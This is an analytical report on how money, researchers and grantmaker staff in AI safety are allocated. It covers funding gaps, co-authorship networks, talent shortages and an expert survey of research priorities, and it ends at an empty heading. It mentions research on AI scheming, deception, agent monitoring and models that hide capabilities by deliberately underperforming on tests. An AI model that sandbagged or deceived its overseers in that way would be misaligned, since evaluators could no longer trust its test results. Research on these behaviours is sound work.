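The best evidence on attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender and preregistered their hypotheses.

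In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read news. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

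The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. A low P-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and the adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

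| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
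| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only rating that fell was in the second study, where people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. The larger third study found a small rise instead. The unadjusted P-value for that rise implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the change of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 is unlikely, though a drop of 0.1 is quite possible. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

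A handful of alarming headlines therefore doesn't seem to make people much less worried about discrimination or lost jobs. Years of such coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited space on a front page. Critics object partly to editors running a story on extinction instead of one on surveillance, and the experiment couldn't test this because Hoes and Gilardi chose which headlines participants saw. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

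Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, concluded that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public for long. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners trying to prevent catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

Even a perfect study of public attitudes could not show where budgets go. A legislator may respond to voters, but a private foundation answers to its owners or trustees. A grantmaker who reads a frightening forecast could care about discrimination as much as before and still move $10 million away from work on it, because they now think the next dollar would achieve more elsewhere.

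### Money

Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI-safety research. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, has increased its giving a great deal since. Whether this spending took money from work on present harms depends on what the donors would have funded instead. Open Philanthropy's other main causes included global poverty and farm animal welfare, so the money would more likely have gone to those than to helping victims of biased software.

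Many of the funders of work on present AI harms are separate from those who fund work on future catastrophe. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described this division around 2023, when the Ford Foundation was backing efforts to reduce bias against disabled people and Open Philanthropy was supporting a group that warned of extinction. In October 2025 Ford and nine other American foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year initiative that the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, valued at $500 million. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security. None of the ten is among the main AI-safety funders in the previous section's table.

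Humanity AI made its first pooled grants in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two well-known critics of the AI industry. The other $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI launched in September for community-led projects on education, labour and culture. A group that fights police surveillance might find it hard to fit its work into any of those subjects.

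Humanity AI's $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, compared with the roughly $1.8 billion that AI-safety funders expect to give in 2026. Neither figure exactly measures its side's funding. Humanity AI pays for arts and education projects that aren't mainly about harm, and other donors, universities and governments also fund research on discrimination. But even an eighteenfold gap would not be evidence of crowding out. The critics would have to show that foundations like Ford and MacArthur would have given more if Coefficient Giving had given less, which could happen if trustees assumed that others were already taking care of AI.

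It is at least as plausible that concern about future catastrophe increases the resources for addressing present harms. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said at the launch that the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies. Warnings of catastrophe have helped make AI a prominent subject, and they may have made foundations with other concerns more willing to spend money on it. No published evidence shows which effect was larger.

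Some of Humanity AI's money may have come from causes unrelated to AI, because the $500 million includes grants that each foundation makes separately. The MacArthur Foundation's separate grants total $10 million so far, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million for a network of journalists who report on AI. If MacArthur would otherwise have spent that money on housing, for example, its AI grants left housing charities with less.

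A few funders support both sides. The Packard Foundation helped found Humanity AI and has also contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023. That fund totals only a little over $10 million, so Packard can't have shifted much money to it from work on present harms. The OpenAI Foundation, which also funds AI safety, could shift far more. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). However, these grants help social services, arts groups and local news organisations explore uses of AI, so cutting them would take little from groups that fight discrimination or surveillance.

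Competition for money may increase in 2027, when Anthropic's employees can begin to give away large sums. Many of them have no established giving programme, unlike the Ford Foundation or Good Ventures, so an engineer with $5 million to donate could fund work on either present harms or future catastrophe.

### Researchers

Roytburg and Miller studied whether people in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then took the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written one together. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors in the same field.

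Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent, so the two groups are further apart than chance would explain.

Other results in the same study make the separation look less severe. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both subjects in their papers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that a few people hold the fields together, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. The figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence seems to arise because a few researchers have very many co-authors, which would be true without any divide.

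Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations because they consider citations a noisy signal. Their network therefore doesn't show whether safety and ethics researchers read each other's work, and it doesn't test for crowding out either. Surgeons and lawyers rarely write papers together, but that isn't evidence that surgery takes recruits from law. If ethics researchers mostly come from law and sociology, and safety researchers from mathematics and physics, growth in safety may draw very few people away from ethics. The two fields are more likely to compete for computer-science students, who could do either.

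Silva and Oduro's data come closer to a test because they track both subjects over time. Ethics papers at their ten conferences increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and from 4.6 to 6.0 percent of all papers, while the number of safety papers grew much faster. At the machine-learning and language conferences, where nearly all the safety papers appear, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 percent. These numbers depend on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts, and a second model agreed only moderately about which papers were central enough to count.

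Ethics research as a whole did not shrink as safety research grew, but it might otherwise have grown more. If ethics would have reached 8 percent of the 20,160 papers published in 2025, the shortfall was about 400 papers. If it would have stayed at 4.6 percent, the same surge of interest in AI risk may have added nearly 300. Finding out which estimate is closer would require following individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller's mixed authors would be a good place to start, since some may have moved from ethics to safety when money became available.

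There is less evidence about company staff. Müller and Spielkamp looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in late August 2025 and found fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. Openings at one time don't show how many people already do each kind of work, or whether a company would have hired more researchers on social effects if it had hired fewer on misalignment.

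The separation between research on safety and research on present harms may do damage even if neither takes resources from the other. Silva and Oduro point to studies which found that filters for toxic language, and some training meant to align models, harm speakers of African American English. But of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. An engineer who searches only the safety literature could miss those studies and release a filter that blocks harmless messages, which people on both sides of the dispute would want to avoid.

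### Society's resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that both camps neglect important work. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They think many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, while other people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them. They announced a nonprofit research lab, STABL, in November 2026.

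Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast may predict that AI will quickly cure most diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. They want researchers to then ask how regulators could speed up drug testing without making it unsafe. They also favour a broad range of defences against AI's risks, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

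Resilience work can help with present and future harms at once. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is better protected from both today's criminals and a future AI system that attacks infrastructure. Suppose one funder cares only about present harms and another only about catastrophe. Each spends $1 million on a specialised project that does one unit of good by that funder's standard and none by the other's. If $1 million of resilience work does 0.7 units of good by each standard, the funders could pool their $2 million and achieve 1.4 units by each standard. The original split therefore misallocates money by both standards, but neither funder would switch alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. If $1 million of resilience work did less than 0.5 units by each standard, the funders should keep their specialised projects.

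Kapoor and colleagues claim that resilience is the most neglected defence, but they give no spending figures to support this, and they are launching an organisation that will work on resilience. The claim is hard to check because hospitals, power companies and public-health agencies spend money on resilience without calling it AI safety. An estimate based on Arb Research's narrow definition of the field would exclude all of that spending.

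## The view that a shortage of staff matters more than priorities

Several grantmakers think much of the money for AI safety is going unused, and that this is a more urgent problem than the neglect of politics, theory or present harms that critics describe. These grantmakers believe good projects are waiting because too few people can assess, found or work on them, so settling the arguments about priorities would move little money.

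### Thirty to sixty people

Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time investigating and recommending AI-safety grants. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation. In a footnote, Hazell calls the figure a low-confidence guess that took 20 minutes, and raises it to 70–90 if programme leaders and advisers are included. Others have since repeated the number without the footnote. If funders give about $1.8 billion in 2026, each of these 30 to 60 people would direct $30–60 million on average.

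At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the bar for funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Even a specialist who thinks a grant is obviously good has to explain it to a senior colleague who knows the subject less well. Hazell also spent about a third of the job on other work, such as advising grantees and hiring.

Money has grown faster than staff. Hazell roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving's programme staff grew 2 to 2.5 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Experienced people who can manage others are scarce, and organisations are reluctant to give a newcomer authority over large sums. Hazell thinks Coefficient Giving has probably also made the mistake of hiring too slowly.

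### From $40 million to $140 million

The best evidence that a shortage of staff limited grantmaking comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, reported that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. The team had tripled its headcount in about a year and had three grant investigators, and it thought the distribution of good done per dollar had "stayed about the same". Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) later gave the totals as $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025.

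If Mendel is right, the team was not running out of good projects at $40 million. Karnofsky once guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. At that rate, 3.5 times as much money would have done about 1.5 times as much good. The average dollar would have done 58 percent less good than before, a drop that a grantmaker would probably notice.

But the number of good projects may have grown at the same time. According to the CEO's letter, better AI models were making experimental safety research more tractable by early 2025. The team also published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process. If the supply of good projects tripled, the good done per dollar could stay the same even if returns diminish steeply within a single year.

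Mendel would reply that grantmakers create some of that supply. The researcher Jason Gross once asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel instead gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to attempt something more ambitious, and they founded Theorem, a company that checks software by mathematical proof. They say they probably would not have been so ambitious otherwise. It is a good example, but Mendel chose it for a job advertisement, and Coefficient Giving has published no list of similar grants that failed.

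The self-assessment is also limited evidence about marginal value. If the best grants did ten units of good per dollar and the weakest did two in both years, the next dollar was worth about two units in both years, even if the average changed. The people who made the assessment had also chosen the grants, and they made it before most of the research could have produced results, so they were mostly judging how promising the projects looked.

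Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The hire should therefore get credit for avoiding a year's delay, not for everything the $30 million achieves. If a grant does 20 percent less good when it comes a year late, the hire does about as much good as $6 million in grants, which is still far more than a salary. The case for hiring depends partly on when transformative AI will arrive, which people dispute. Someone who expects it in 2028 would consider a year's delay much more harmful than someone who expects it in 2045.

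Coefficient Giving has since found ways to move more money per grantmaker, including shorter investigations and larger grants, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. It still says staff time is its main constraint. But if a funder can give much more by investigating grants less, its staff shortage is partly a choice. We don't yet know whether the larger grants do as much good per dollar.

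### The exchange of May 2026

Muehlhauser's appeal for applicants, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, drew a long argument. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes served as a Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked how a funder could lack the staff to spend its money when well-known organisations still needed funding. He named five that could each use another $10 million: METR, Apollo Research, MATS, Palisade and Tarbell. Another participant pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year, though perhaps not at that level.

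Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving likes can still be short of money.

Some groups want less of their income to come from Coefficient Giving, but money from other funders is scarcer. More staff at Coefficient Giving wouldn't help these groups. This could be misallocation between funders, which the funders could reduce by swapping grantees, as in the earlier example of Tallinn and Good Ventures.

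Other groups could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. This is a judgement about priorities. Alexander had claimed only that the extra grants would do more good than harm, which is a much lower standard. Still, this reason is hard to reconcile with a complaint about idle money. Adding $10 million to a grant for a group the staff already know should take little of their time. If they decline, they must think the money will do more good later, despite the delay. They may be right, but then the money is unspent because of a judgement about timing as well as a lack of staff.

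A third set of groups became able to use more money soon after their last grant, but they have to wait for it because Coefficient Giving can't reassess every grantee every few months. A funder can shorten this delay without hiring anyone, for example by promising a second payment if the group meets its recruitment target.

The remaining groups are waiting for renewal or expansion. They are also delayed, but someone has to decide who goes first. Suppose 600 projects are waiting, of which 100 would each do 10 units of good and 500 would each do 1. The table shows the total good done if staff pick projects at random, if the funder hires 50% more staff, and if the original staff start with the best projects.

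| Projects the original staff have time for | Random order | Random order, 50% more staff | Best projects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 250 | 375 | 1,000 |

Hiring helps more than better priorities when the staff shortage is mild, but better priorities help far more when it is severe, provided that staff can roughly tell the best projects from the rest before investigating them. A more severe shortage therefore weakens the claim that priorities hardly matter.

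Muehlhauser added that new hires on the AI governance team would probably spend most of their time on strategy and on creating new organisations, not on the queue. Berger, the CEO, explains in the letter that many of the funder's best grants went to groups that barely existed until its staff recruited a founder, but that then turned out to be far above the bar. Spending scarce staff time this way may be a good choice, but it means that established groups wait because the funder ranks other work higher.

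One participant suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would take little effort and would show how much of the unmet need comes from delay. Without that information, Muehlhauser's list plausibly explains Alexander's puzzle but doesn't show that staff shortages account for most of it.

### Are there enough projects to assess?

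Marcus Abramovitch, another participant, doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of roughly 50 grantmakers, and many of those 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grant. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be better to count the people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so the ratio is weak evidence about whether the field needs more grantmakers.

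Aaron Scher argued that if strong applicants are plentiful, a funder with lots of money can approve more of them quickly. If they are scarce, more assessors will help only if they can create good projects, and Scher had seen little evidence of how often that works. Grantmakers disagree about whether strong applicants are scarce. Hazell saw good proposals go unfunded, while Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff had been a bottleneck but was surprised at how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects his team was missing. Both could be right, since Hazell worked on governance. In 2026 Coefficient Giving started *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on problems "that no one owns", which suggests that it now considers founders scarce as well.

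Other participants asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire more people. It had extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but it eventually received over 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Both could be true if few of the applicants were suitable. Muehlhauser said the bar was high partly because managers' time is scarce too. But if waiting a year really reduces a grant's value by a fifth, even someone whose grants were 10 percent worse than a colleague's would be worth hiring, unless they took up a lot of a manager's time or made a grant that did serious harm.

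Dividing the job can also save time. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* splits it into working out what the field needs, designing a project, and finding someone to run it. At present, an applicant usually has to do all three, and one grantmaker has to judge the result. If specialists did the first two, the grantmaker would only need to judge whether a particular person could carry out the plan.

Hiring also changes a funder's priorities in practice. Mendel wrote that if Coefficient Giving isn't doing something an outsider wants, this is probably because it lacks the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A colleague commented that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas less well. So some of what theorists see as prejudice against their work may be a gap in the staff's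 knowledge. A funder that hires a theorist will probably fund more theory, even if its official priorities stay the same.

### Researchers and the people who train them

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people research organisations needed. Many talented juniors were applying, but organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them, even where there was money for salaries. Employers therefore looked for people who could work with little guidance. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a respected colleague's endorsement, more than credentials or publications.

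AI agents seem to be making this worse. Interviewees said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. They expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years. The interviews give impressions, not measurements, and MATS may be biased because it trains researchers for these employers, though its finding that many juniors are hard to place doesn't obviously promote its programme.

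Training programmes still mostly produce junior researchers. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept under 3 percent of applicants. Zurek found far less training for other jobs. Almost half of the openings at AI companies on one careers site called for information-security skills, but very few programmes taught them. Organisations also struggled to find senior operations staff, without whom they can't easily take on more researchers.

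The field is misallocating its training money if the next dollar would do more good training security or operations staff than funding another research fellowship. People with different worldviews could agree on this, because a lab that studies deception and a group that lobbies for a pause both need someone to run their finances. Vacancies alone don't prove that the money is misallocated, because much of the shortage is of experienced people, and a three-month course may not produce them. Paying experienced managers enough to leave other industries might work better.

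Information about where fellowship graduates go is incomplete. Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go*, looked at more than 600 alumni of several fellowships and found that about the same share stayed in AI safety as at MATS, roughly 80 percent. Most of those who stayed worked at nonprofits. But Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who left the field have less reason to mention it. If only 40 percent of the missing alumni stayed, the rate for all alumni would be between 53 and 60 percent.

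The numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 80 percent of 2,000 graduates stayed, 1,600 people would join in a single year, more than Abramovitch's estimate of the entire field. Either the field is much larger than that, or many people attend several programmes, or far fewer stay. Without knowing which, it's hard to say whether the field needs more fellowships or fewer.

### Whose priorities newcomers learn

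Funders openly tell researchers what they would like them to study. In its 2025 call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy described 21 research areas, marking its favourites with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger. It encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star.

Mentors and employers probably have a similar influence. Many employers told MATS Research that they currently wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an established research agenda. Yet most of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Even a very able newcomer who thinks a mentor's agenda is mistaken may find it harder to get a place with that mentor, or the useful reference that comes from doing well there.

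Some of this influence is useful, since a beginner usually knows less than a mentor about which questions are worth asking. It becomes a problem if the mentors share a mistake. A grantmaker's worldview can also considerably narrow the choice of questions. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a policy of funding only work that might delay or avert an unaligned superintelligence, especially work that makes an aligned one more likely to come first. A researcher who wants to study biased hiring software would have to seek funding elsewhere.

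Deciding how much to spend on training also requires a judgement about priorities. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker describes moving from technical grants to field-building because field-building seemed several times as impactful in 2021. The gap has since narrowed, but the grantmaker still considers field-building massively underrated. Someone who expects powerful AI within two years might prefer to spend the same money on people who are already trained.

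None of this shows how many newcomers would have chosen differently without the pressure. A researcher could ask applicants to rank topics before they see the list of mentors, then compare those rankings with what they work on two years later. Applicants who were narrowly rejected by a programme would be a useful comparison group.

### What it costs to change direction

If researchers could easily change subject, early steering would matter little. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how easily scientists change subject in response to funding from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency regularly sets aside about $2–3 million for a competition on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. If scientists ignore well-funded competitions a little outside their field but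 enter smaller ones within it, their choices show how much they would need to gain to change subject.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, which is more than the agency awards under any of its common grants. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a modest change of one standard deviation took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no figure, but it does say that the switching costs may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

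A topic's similarity to a scientist's previous work mattered much more than the size of the prize. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers also compared winners with equally good applicants who lost because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more and moved their work closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

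AI-safety researchers may be easier to move to a new topic than biomedical scientists, who often have laboratories and specialised staff. A 23-year-old programmer with no publications may change subject for a fellowship, while a professor with six doctoral students is more like the people Myers studied. This helps explain why the field can attract thousands of juniors and still lack people to supervise them. Mistakes about priorities also become harder to correct as today's fellows gain experience over the next ten years, so arguments about priorities may still matter during a staff shortage.

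Researchers who do move also need the new money to last. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and his associates, and hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Some people had already left jobs to start projects with its support and now had to compete for other funders' money. Nobody has published a reliable count of them.

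Suppose such a researcher does one unit of good a year in her present job and could do 1.5 in AI safety after a year of retraining. Over five years she would do 5 units if she stayed, and 6 if she moved and the funding lasted. If the funding ended after two years, and she then lost a year finding work and catching up in her old field, she would do only 3.5. She should move only if she thinks the funding is more than 60 percent likely to last. Many people who moved in 2022 could reasonably have thought so, because FTX's fraud was not yet public.

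The same calculation applies to anyone who changes career in the hope of a grant from Anthropic's employees. Longer grants, such as the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving recently gave Epoch AI, can reduce the risk. But FTX also made promises to its grantees, so a researcher about to leave a safe job would do well to ask how much of the money has already arrived.

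## Whether money and research match experts' priorities

Critics of every kind think the field neglects something. If experts could tell us which research would help most, we could compare their answers with where money and people go. Since 2025, researchers have published a good deal of data on both experts' priorities and the allocation of money and people, but they sorted the work into different categories and counted different things.

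### Fifty-three experts and 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed ratings. The team divided technical work on AI safety and security into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them, mostly people whose papers the team had picked as examples of the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied. They each chose the categories they knew about and could skip any area within them. In total they made 546 assessments, about five per area.

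Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage). The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million more on the area over two years would bring significant and measurable progress.

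O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 and 3 |
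| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 and 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 and 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 and 4 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 and 16 |
| Metrics and tests for groups of AI agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 and 7 |
| Security of groups of AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 7 and 6 |
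| Measuring cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 | 4 and 4 |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 and 4 |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of these ten as work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Their six must include the tests for groups of agents and the search for hidden capabilities, such as skills that a model conceals by deliberately underperforming on a test.

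Theoretical work ranked much lower. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system is safe, came 54th, and the mathematics of how neural networks find good solutions during training came last of the 76 scored areas. Some security work scored high on importance but low on tractability. For example, controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) averaged 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could pay for work like this, which may need far more than $10 million.

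They also used the variance of the answers to measure how much the raters of each area agreed. Agreement was strongest on finding hidden capabilities, where a typical answer was about half a point from the average. The next strongest agreement was on the security of groups of agents, checks on whether interpretability methods work, evaluation design, and agent monitoring.

The raters disagreed most about AI architectures designed so that people can prove things about them. Twelve people rated that area's importance on a five-point scale. The average was 3.92, but a typical answer was about 1.7 points away from it, so the average describes few raters' opinions. The second-largest disagreement was over feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a model represent and how they produce an answer. Data-centre security came third.

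### Three or four ratings

Six of the top ten areas were each rated by three or four people. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks came second because two people rated their importance 5 and one rated it 4. If one of the people who gave a 5 had given a 3, the area would have come 14th. The ranking depends much less on how O'Brien and colleagues combined the answers. Scoring them from 0 to 4 rather than 1 to 5 would leave the top ten in the same order.

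Different people also rated different areas. Even the area with the most raters was rated by only 16 of the 53 respondents, so an area could rank high because its specialists are generous. O'Brien and colleagues worried that respondents might favour their own subjects, but they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. The low scores for theory suggest that this bias isn't universal, since the people who rated the mathematics of deep learning had chosen that category themselves. But there were only three of them, so it's hard to conclude much from their scores.

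O'Brien and colleagues didn't rank the 29 areas with two or fewer ratings each. These include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as testing whether AI can automate AI research, which many people in the field now consider one of the most important things to measure. The survey also left out policy. So we can't use it to judge whether present harms deserve more money than future catastrophe, or whether lobbying deserves more than research.

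For funders with less than $10 million to spend over two years, O'Brien and colleagues recommend independent tests of dangerous capabilities, testbeds for groups of agents, and tools for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly). They say all three have high promise and strong expert consensus. But the five areas in their scalable-oversight category rank between 32nd and 69th. They may have meant agent monitoring, which ranked fourth. A funder who read only the summary could back the wrong research.

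They also call capability testing "undercapitalized relative to its importance", though they had no figures for how much funding the area already receives. Of the 31 respondents who rated this kind of work highly, five wrote that a lack of money for talented people was the main obstacle.

### Papers

The best count of papers, from 2026, covered all 55,794 that three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract, labelled 2,328 of the papers as AI safety, and sorted those by subject.

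| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Resistance to deliberately misleading inputs | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
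| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Seven other subjects | 80 | 3.4% |

Safety papers grew from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, counted before that year's NeurIPS. The count leaves out rejected papers, preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where the compilers warn that much safety research appears. It also depends on how the model separated safety from neighbouring subjects. For example, the model put some work on explaining AI decisions in a separate class with reliability, so the interpretability figure could be too low.

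Most safety papers seem to have no connection with the organisations and funders discussed in this report. The compilers found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text they could get. That share has fallen, from five of the nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the Long-Term Future Fund in ten. Even if the largest funder changed its priorities completely, most of these papers would probably still appear.

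### Staff

One person estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, with 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. Three years earlier, the same person had estimated 300 for technical research and 100 for the rest. The estimator searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed how many staff at each one worked on safety.

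The list's entries are rough. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and someone at a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 people credited to it did relevant work. The list mostly omits university researchers who don't belong to a safety organisation. It also assigns each organisation only one subject, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although Anthropic has teams for many other kinds of safety work.

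The list's largest omission is work inside AI companies. It includes 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people, "in some sense", work on adjusting models to behave well, and most company teams that train models after their initial training do some of this. If each person costs $500,000 a year, a guess that excludes computing, 500 people would cost $250 million a year, about 70 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025.

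Companies would do much of this work even if nobody there worried about safety, because customers don't want a chatbot that ignores instructions. The nearest equivalent in the survey, training models on feedback from other AI systems, ranked 69th out of 76. But that ranking is a weak reason to call the companies' 500 people a misallocation of AI-safety resources, since no funder could move them to studying bioweapon risks by changing a grant budget.

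### Grants

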